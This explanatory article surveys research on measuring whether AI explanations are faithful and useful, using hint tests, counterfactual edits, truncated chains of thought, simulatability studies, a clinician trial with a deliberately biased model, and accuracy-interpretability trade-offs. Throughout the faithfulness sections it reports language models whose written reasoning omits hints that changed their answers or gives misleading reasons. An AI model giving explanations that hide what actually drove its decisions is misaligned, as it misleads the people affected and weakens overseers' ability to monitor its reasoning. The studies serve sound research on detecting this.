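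Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the cases he analysed. With Claude Sonnet 4 judging the reasoning, scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of mentions, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model.

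Where researchers look for the hint matters even more. A rough keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompts told the models to select an answer, not justify it, which may account for much of this gap. But an applicant would normally see the letter and not the reasoning, so the bank would have to test the letter.

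### Deciding whether an explanation mentions the hint

A person or program has to judge whether each explanation mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three automatic methods on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gives an overall score of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword raises the score to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gives 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods.

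| What the hint says | Keywords, then a panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Scores from the keyword search and from Claude Sonnet 4 differ most for the professor hint because models often mention the professor's view, work through the problem, and then report reaching the same answer. The keyword search counts this as a mention of the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 often does not, because the text gives the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to faithfulness. The model chose this answer only after the hint appeared,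 so an explanation that credits independent analysis is probably wrong about the cause.

The choice of method also changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate, and recommends publishing the range of scores from at least two methods.

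Language models also make mistakes as judges. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three of them on chains of thought, some of which researchers had altered. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, catching 94.7% of the altered chains, but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered ones.

### Editing the reasons a model cites

A counterfactual test checks a prediction that follows from the explanation. If the bank's letter cites missed payments as the reason for a refusal, the bank can delete them from the file and run the assistant again. If the assistant now approves the loan, the missed payments affected the decision. If it still refuses, the letter may be wrong, or the applicant's low income may have been enough for a refusal by itself.

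In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested the faithfulness of three forms of self-explanation. They had models list the important words, blank those words out, or rewrite the text so that the answer would change. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, rewriting was the most faithful form for Llama 2, listing for Mistral, and blanking out for Falcon 40B. A good result for one form is therefore weak evidence for another, even with the same model.

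Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, concentrated on rewriting. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model then changed the text as little as possible to reverse its own answer, and classified the new version. The score is the flip rate:

flip rate = rewritten texts that get a different answer ÷ all rewritten texts

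Larger models did much better, with each doubling in size associated with a rise of 12 percentage points. In one version of the test, the models had to identify the key evidence before rewriting. This step made the explanations more plausible, since the edits overlapped more with the words people marked as important, but less faithful, since the flip rate fell.

A high flip rate doesn't show that a model has identified its original reason. If the model approved a loan because of a high salary, it could flip the decision by adding a bankruptcy to the file, without revealing that the salary mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues reduce this problem by also measuring how much of the original text survives, but adding a single word can sometimes introduce a new reason.

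Atanasova and colleagues insert words that change a model's answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, the model compares a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Its first answer is that the description neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. When the researchers change "suit" to "blue suit", its answer is that the two contradict each other, but its explanation is that a man is not a tall person, and it doesn't mention "blue".

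The tested models were small and produced both answers and explanations. In the worst result on this task, insertions changed the answer for 67% of the texts, and 55% of the explanations for those changed answers did not mention the insertion. This means 37% of all texts had a changed answer whose explanation did not mention the insertion. On a set of common-sense questions, the worst equivalent figure was 59%.

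Atanasova and colleagues caution against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. An inserted word can shift a model's focus to another part of the text, so an explanation that cites that part may be right. Trying more insertions can also turn up more failures, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable. Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 insertions per text with each search method, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20.

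### Cutting or altering the written reasoning

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what remained. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the answer was probably settled before the reasoning began. Their score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over all the cutoff points.

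The score was 0.44 on algebra problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions. The model had little need for written reasoning on the science questions, since it had answered 96% of them correctly without any.

In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of the population that has at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and, since that was not an option, chose 4.67%. The mistake changed the answer, so the model was using its written reasoning. The algebra problems again scored highest and the easy science questions lowest.

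Later work uses a more sensitive version of the cutting test. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the model's confidence falls, even if the answer stays the same:

score of step i = log p(answer given all steps) − log p(answer given only the steps before i)

If removing step 3 and everything after it cuts the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.45, the score of step 3 is log 2, or about 0.69. The score covers all the removed steps together, so it can't show whether step 3 or step 4 mattered.

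Reasoning can be accurate even if the answer doesn't change, because, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a model can settle on an answer first and then describe its reasons accurately. The test can also miss incomplete reasoning. Suppose an applicant's postcode leads the loan assistant to write about her low savings, and this text leads it to refuse her. Deleting the text changes the decision, so the reasoning passes the test even though it doesn't mention the postcode.

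### Expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench

All these tests are easier to use on a whole model than on one explanation. An applicant can't tell from a hint score of 75% whether her letter is among the other 25%. FaithCoT-Bench tests whether automatic methods can identify individual unfaithful explanations. Shen and colleagues collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful.

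About a third of the chains were unfaithful. The experts attributed some of these to reasoning that justified an answer already chosen, and somewhat more to steps that didn't properly connect with the question or the answer. Correctness was a poor guide to faithfulness, because 185 unfaithful chains led to a right answer and 189 faithful chains led to a wrong one.

Shen and colleagues then compared nine detection methods and two simple baselines by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. A language model acting as a judge scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Methods that cut or altered the reasoning usually did worse, although adding mistakes worked fairly well on mathematics.

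The judges' success may reflect how the labels were made more than an ability to detect unfaithful explanations. The experts could not observe how the models reached their answers, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided evidence. A language model that reads the same text can learn or follow the same criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies here too. The experts agreed closely on the labels, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle.

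Shen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models produce more deceptive reasoning, because detection scores were lower for them. The judge that assesses the whole chain averaged 72 for two small open models and 52 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the average score for random guessing also fell, from 40 to 25, as one would expect if unfaithful chains were rarer in the stronger models. The judge's lead over guessing was therefore nearly the same for both groups, at 32 and 28 points, so the lower detection scores are weak support for the claim.

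### A combined score for medical explanations

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility and faithfulness in one score for explanations of answers to medical questions. The formula looks complicated but simplifies to the harmonic mean:

LExT = 2PF ÷ (P + F)

Here P is plausibility and F is faithfulness, both from 0 to 1. When the two differ, their harmonic mean is lower than their ordinary average. For example, on questions about pain treatment, Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness, so its LExT score is 0.36, compared with an ordinary average of 0.51.

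To measure faithfulness, Shailya and colleagues rewrite a model's explanation so that it supports the opposite answer, and check whether the model changes its answer to match. They also ask the model for the five keywords that matter most, remove them, and check whether it now says it lacks the information to answer. A third measure tests whether the explanation contains the answers to questions about itself, but 11 of the 12 published faithfulness scores average only the first two measures.

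Llama 3 had the highest LExT score on the pain questions, at 0.66, and Gemma had the highest on the medical research questions, at 0.69. Each outscored all three models with special medical training. Gemma's faithfulness score rose from 0.23 on the pain questions to 0.65 on the research questions, so a model's result on one set did not predict its result on the other.

Some of the components are doubtful measures of explanation quality. A model that answers "unknown" by default can do well on the keyword test, and Shailya and colleagues report that Meditron, a medical model, does this. Conversely, a model may do badly because it can still answer correctly from general medical knowledge after the keywords are removed. Half of the plausibility score measures consistency, on which every model scored at least 0.96, so it raises all the plausibility scores and barely separates the models. A hospital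 would learn more from the separate measures than from the combined score.

### The dispute over unmentioned hints

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any explanation leaves things out, and omitting one influence doesn't make the rest false.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. A hint test marked at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another trains the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. Many of the failed explanations passed these tests. On every set of questions, at least half of the failed Llama 3.2 3B explanations they could check passed the forgetting test. Gemma 3 4B tended to do better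 with the dots and worse with forgetting, so the models ranked differently on the two tests.

They also gave the models more attempts. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of explanations given for answers that switched to the hinted one, c is the number of those explanations that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k explanations from n. With a hint from a professor, Gemma's score approached 90% at 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With hints in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

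This shows that Gemma can produce an explanation that mentions the professor, but not that it usually does. If 10 out of 100 explanations mention a hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%. Faithful@1 is the figure that matters to a refused applicant, because she gets only one letter.

Zaman and Srivastava make a better argument. They find that part of a hint's influence can pass through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint, so the reasoning does help to produce the answer. But the hint is important in these tests, because the model gave a different answer without it. If the branch manager's note turned an approval into a refusal, a letter that discusses only savings is misleading, whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

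However, a model that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily being deceptive, because it may be unable to report that it used the hint. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Parsa Mirtaheri and Mikhail Belkin trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would use a hint from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. The classifiers were as accurate as a language model that read the full chain of thought. The model therefore had information about the hint's influence from the start, but that doesn't mean it could put that information into words.

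Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a Cornish and Rogers study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An inability to report hints is unlikely to explain such a large difference on its own. The model may have learned in training to comment on suspicious material and to use helpful material without mentioning it, which it could do without intending to conceal anything.

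### Larger and newer models

The tests give different results on whether larger models explain themselves better. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, Kalyvas and colleagues found that they were more faithful, and Young found no clear relationship with size. These results needn't conflict, because the tests' scores depend on different abilities. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, which lowers its score when researchers cut that reasoning. It is also better at editing text, which raises its flip rate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports the first point by citing research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have reached it.

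Few comparable scores exist for the leading models of late 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a review from November 2026, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate research but doesn't routinely include such results in its safety reports. The review cites an outside evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues as a possible way to compare developers. Until more tests of this kind exist, a bank choosing between the newest models would have to run its own tests, using the factors it most wants to keep out of its lending decisions.

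## Testing whether explanations help people predict and decide

If the loan assistant's explanations reveal how it works, loan officers who read them should get better at predicting its decisions. Researchers call this simulatability: how well someone who has seen explanations can predict what the model will do on new inputs. In the basic experiment, one group sees a model's outputs with explanations and another sees the outputs alone. Both groups then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and the score is the difference:

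simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose two groups of loan officers study the same 20 past files and then predict the assistant's decisions on 50 new ones. The officers who saw only the decisions get 30 right on average, or 60%. Those who also saw explanations get 35 right, or 70%, a gain of 10 percentage points.

People can easily do well on such a test without understanding the model. An explanation of the output they have to predict may reveal it. And if the model is right 90% of the time, people can predict 90% of its outputs by working out the right answers themselves. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) addressed the first problem by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained, and the second by choosing inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them.

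### An early test with students

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weights for words or personal details
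- a rule that usually guarantees the output, from a method called Anchor
- a similar example, or prototype, from the training data
- a series of small edits that changes the output
- a combination of all four

Each student made predictions first without explanations and then with them. One version of the test used new inputs, and the other used edited versions of inputs whose original outputs the student had seen.

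Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. Explanations clearly improved accuracy in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on incomes but only 1 point on reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy by almost 10 points on edited inputs but did not help with new ones. The combination produced no clear gain.

These estimates have margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed moderate gains. The two clear results came from 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would look clear by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice would make explanations look more useful than they were, so it can't account for the lack of improvement elsewhere.

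One test item shows how an explanation can be correct but unhelpful. A model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this rating. The students had to predict the model's rating after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and some other words were changed. Anchor's rule didn't help them because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

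The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Predicting from a language model's own words

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to self-explanations. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

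Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and asked people which answers the explanation implied. They left out questions for which it implied no answer, about 40% of the total on one set of yes/no questions, and calculated:

precision = expected answers that match the model's real answers ÷ all expected answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between the related questions

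If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of those answers, precision is 75%. Generality is high if the eight questions are very different from one another. An explanation that covers all birds is more general than one that covers only eagles.

On the yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the model answered were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation. The correlation was about 0.01, even though different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour easier to predict.

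Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without explanations, so precision is not a simulatability gain and doesn't show how much the normal explanations helped. When the researchers made models argue for answers the models had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. The test can therefore detect very bad explanations.

### Using a language model as the predictor

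Experiments with people are slow, so Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, used GPT-4 as the predictor. ALMANACS is a benchmark of yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring and flattery. Most have no agreed right answer, so GPT-4 can't predict a model's answer just by knowing the facts. For each test question, GPT-4 sees ten similar questions with the model's answers, with or without explanations. It then estimates the probability that the model will say yes. The main score measures how far this estimate is from the true probability:

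error = y × log(y ÷ p) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) ÷ (1 − p))

Here y is the model's real probability of saying yes and p is GPT-4's estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. If y is 0.8 and p is 0.6, the error is about 0.09 with natural logarithms.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two small models: attention weights, Integrated Gradients, the model's own reasoning, and similar questions with different answers. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With them, it was 0.09–0.10 and 0.08–0.10, so no method reliably helped. Similar questions with different answers reduced the error for one model on flattery from 0.19 to 0.15. But the other model's reasoning raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about a model's awareness of its own situation.

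GPT-4 might have been unable to use explanations, so Mills and colleagues built an artificial model with a known formula and wrote accurate explanations of it. A vague description cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people also made predictions on part of the benchmark, and again no method clearly helped overall. On hiring questions, however, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4.

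### What newer studies have found

These three studies are now old. Hase and Bansal tested small classifiers, and Mills and colleagues tested language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Self-explanations have done better in more recent studies, at least when another language model makes the predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, a model read a patient's details, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted its answer for another case that differed in at most two details. Because high accuracy without explanations leaves little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

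normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the loan officers above, the normalised gain is (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 25%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Averaged across models, the gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but 6% on moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They conclude that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack. The drop supports this, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained. Most of the benefit may therefore come from any sensible argument for the answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached it.

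Some explanations were also badly misleading. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, giving the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse in a different test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to forecast whether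 such an edit would change the behaviour.

None of the three tools tested, which included sparse autoencoders, did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually described both the detail that mattered and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool produces descriptions in ordinary language, which gave the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

Language models can also predict well while making little use of explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifiers were wrong half the time. On several data sets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the category names. Adding explanations made little difference. In one comparison, an explanation method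 that described the category "dentist" with words such as "teeth" scored the same as one that used "Scholarship" and "Professor".

Hiding the category names should force a predictor to use the explanations, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only stated the hidden name, such as "surgeon" for category 0. It beat every genuine method that describes a classifier in terms of concepts, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including this kind of empty explanation as a control and testing more cases where the classifier is wrong. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write out their reasoning, so leading models may use explanations better.

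### Confidence without accuracy

Results from automatic predictors may not apply to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked language models and people to predict a model's answers to altered yes/no questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one. For 28 people reading GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

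Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models, but a 2-point gain in accuracy in so small a study is weak evidence for that. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, much more than the accuracy gain can justify. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

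The same thing can happen when people use a model's advice to make decisions. Suppose the loan assistant is right about 80 of 100 files. Without explanations, an officer accepts 70 of its 80 right recommendations and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. She rejects the other 10 wrong ones, so 80 of her decisions are correct. With explanations, she accepts 75 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones. She rejects only 5 wrong ones, so 80 of her decisions are still correct. She now accepts 90 recommendations instead of 80, but her decisions are no more accurate.

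*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. Dembinsky and colleagues cite similar research in which people trusted predictions more when an explanation came with them, often without examining it carefully.

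Explanations don't always increase trust, though. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which heat maps explaining a model's guesses of people's ages had no effect on users' trust. Explanations can also reduce misplaced trust if they make mistakes easy to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Whether people followed wrong advice depended partly on how hard the maze was and how much effort it took to check the explanation.

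### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model. In the study, 457 US clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older.

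The study randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also receive explanations and 231 to receive none. The explanations were heat maps of the X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy without any AI was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. The heat maps may have made no difference, or even slightly reduced accuracy. Even at the top of the interval, they would have prevented only about two-thirds of the accuracy loss caused by the biased model. This is stronger evidence about decisions than a prediction test with students, because the clinicians made the kind of judgement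 they make at work. But they were judging written cases in a survey, and might have been more careful with real patients.

The type of explanation may be part of the problem. A heat map can highlight part of an X-ray, but it can't show that the model relied on the patient's age. An accurate sentence saying so would have been easier to challenge. The trial shows that these heat maps offered little protection, but it doesn't show that other kinds of explanation would fail.

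### Language models as judges

Some benchmarks skip the prediction task and ask language models to rate explanations directly. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, use five small models that can read images and text. The judges rate explanations from concept bottleneck models, which classify an image by first scoring it for named concepts, such as a bird's beak shape. Each judge sees the image, the correct answer, the model's answer and up to five of the concepts that contributed most. It gives a rating from 1 to 9, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

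score = (sum of the five ratings − 5) ÷ 40

Ratings of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 6 add up to 32, so the score is 27 ÷ 40, or 0.675. A method's overall score on a data set is the average over 100 images.

To check the judges, Karadag and colleagues made 900 pairs of explanations from three methods. Three people, mostly students, compared each pair and chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and 12% had no majority. Where people had clear preferences, the judges' combined scores matched 70.7% of them, compared with 50% for random rankings. Agreement rose to 83.3% where people were unanimous. With ties included, the judges matched 56.9% of the verdicts, compared with about 35% by chance.

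These figures are probably a little high. Karadag and colleagues tried three rating scales and two ways of combining the judges, chose the version that best matched the human preferences, and reported its agreement with those same preferences. A new set of human comparisons would be a fairer test.

However, they had good reason to have the judges rate explanations one at a time. When a judge compared two side by side, swapping their order changed its preference in 17–33% of cases, depending on the judge.

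The CBX-Bench score measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The judges' instructions define faithfulness as whether the concepts' weights seem plausible, and reserve the top rating for explanations that an expert "would find convincing". The judges never change a concept to see whether the output changes, and they can't tell whether a concept's name is accurate. For example, a model's "curved beak" score might really respond to the branch a bird is sitting on, and the judges would still reward the explanation if the bird in the picture had a curved beak. Karadag and colleagues warn that a top ranking does not prove an explanation fully faithful.

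## Measuring what explainability costs in accuracy

An explanation score means little without the model's accuracy, because a model can be perfectly explainable and useless. Suppose a bank's model approves every loan applicant. The explanation for each decision, that the model approves everyone, is short and completely faithful, and anyone who reads it can predict the next decision. But the bank loses money on every borrower who fails to repay.

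### Accuracy cost and fidelity

The simplest measure of what explainability costs is a subtraction:

accuracy cost = accuracy of the best unrestricted model − accuracy of the explainable model

An unrestricted model, often called a black box, can have any design, however hard it is to understand. Suppose the bank tests its models on 1,000 past loans, of which borrowers repaid 800. A black box predicts 870 outcomes correctly and a short points table predicts 850, so the points table is 2 percentage points less accurate (85% against 87%). Approving everyone would be right 800 times, or 80%, which is 7 points less accurate than the black box.

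The bank could instead keep the black box and use the points table as a stand-in to explain it. What matters then is fidelity:

fidelity = cases where the stand-in agrees with the original ÷ all cases

If the black box and the points table agree on 900 of the 1,000 loans, fidelity is 90%. In each of the other 100 cases, exactly one is right: the black box 60 times and the points table 40 times, which accounts for the 20-loan gap in accuracy. The bank makes 20 more mistakes if it lets the points table decide, but every explanation is exact. Letting the black box decide avoids those mistakes, but for 100 applicants the explanation supports the opposite decision.

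Researchers can compare several models by plotting accuracy against a measure of explanation quality. The table gives invented figures for the bank, using the number of factors a person has to read as the measure.

| Model | Factors to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 80% |
| Short points table | 4 | 85% |
| Decision tree | 12 | 84% |
| Long points table | 20 | 86.5% |
| Black box | 300 | 87% |

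The decision tree is longer and less accurate than the short points table, so the bank has no reason to use it. The other four form what economists call a Pareto frontier, where improving one quantity means giving up some of the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a way to choose among such models, which is to minimise:

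share of wrong predictions + λ × size of the model

Here λ is the accuracy the bank would give up to remove one factor. If λ is 0.01, an extra factor has to reduce the error rate by at least 1 percentage point to be worth including. The short points table then scores 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, which is better than 0.20 for approving everyone and 0.335 for the long table.

Counting factors is only one way to measure explanation quality. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* measured the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in a user study of five common algorithms on four data sets.

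### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tables of data whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age, income and debts. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once it is properly prepared.

Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. A benchmark with a fixed data set can't measure this benefit, so it may overstate how much explainability reduces accuracy.

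Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, with a model that has only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may be much less accurate than the best model that doesn't have to be interpretable. Rudin also cites stronger evidence from research in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

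Rudin objects to stand-in models because one with 90% fidelity is wrong about the original 10% of the time, so nobody can trust a particular explanation. A stand-in with 100% fidelity could replace the original. High fidelity also doesn't show that the stand-in uses the same reasons as the original. A black box might predict arrests from age and criminal record, while a stand-in gets nearly the same answers from race, because race is correlated with both. It would then be false to tell a defendant that the black box based its prediction on race.

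Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images but thinks developers can build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy. A later survey by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, reports that making a model very small almost always reduces accuracy, but finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This broader claim is hard to test because, in Rudin's view, interpretability means different things in different fields. If one restricted model loses accuracy, a defender can always reply that another kind of restriction would have worked.

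### Additive models on tables of data

The most direct tests of Rudin's claim use generalised additive models, which calculate a separate score for each factor and add them up:

total score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a fixed starting value and each f is a curve that a person can look at. A loan officer could see how the score changes as income rises and read off exactly how much an applicant's income contributed to it. The basic version can't represent a debt that is harmless on a high income but serious on a low one. Many newer versions therefore add scores for pairs of factors, and software displays these scores as coloured maps.

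Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Interpretable models may still be less accurate on particular data sets, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives an example. The table shows prediction errors on two of Koike's six data sets for the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, and BAM, Koike's own model, which allows only 15 components, each with a simple, smooth shape.

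| Model | Error on California house prices | Error on bike rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 141.9 |
| EBM, single factors only | 0.550 | 99.8 |
| BAM, 15 simple components | 0.589 | 66.0 |
| EBM with pairs of factors | 0.462 | 49.4 |
| Better of two black boxes | 0.469 | 40.6 |

On house prices, the EBM with pairs did as well as the better black box. On bike rentals, its error was about 22% higher, and without pairs it was more than twice as high. Koike attributes the difference between the additive models to strong interactions between factors in the rental data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)* also warns that basic additive models perform worse when interactions among many factors dominate.

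The EBM with pairs did at least as well as the better black box on four of the six data sets. But Koike ran one of the black boxes, XGBoost, with its default settings, and tuning it might have shown a larger loss of accuracy from using the EBM.

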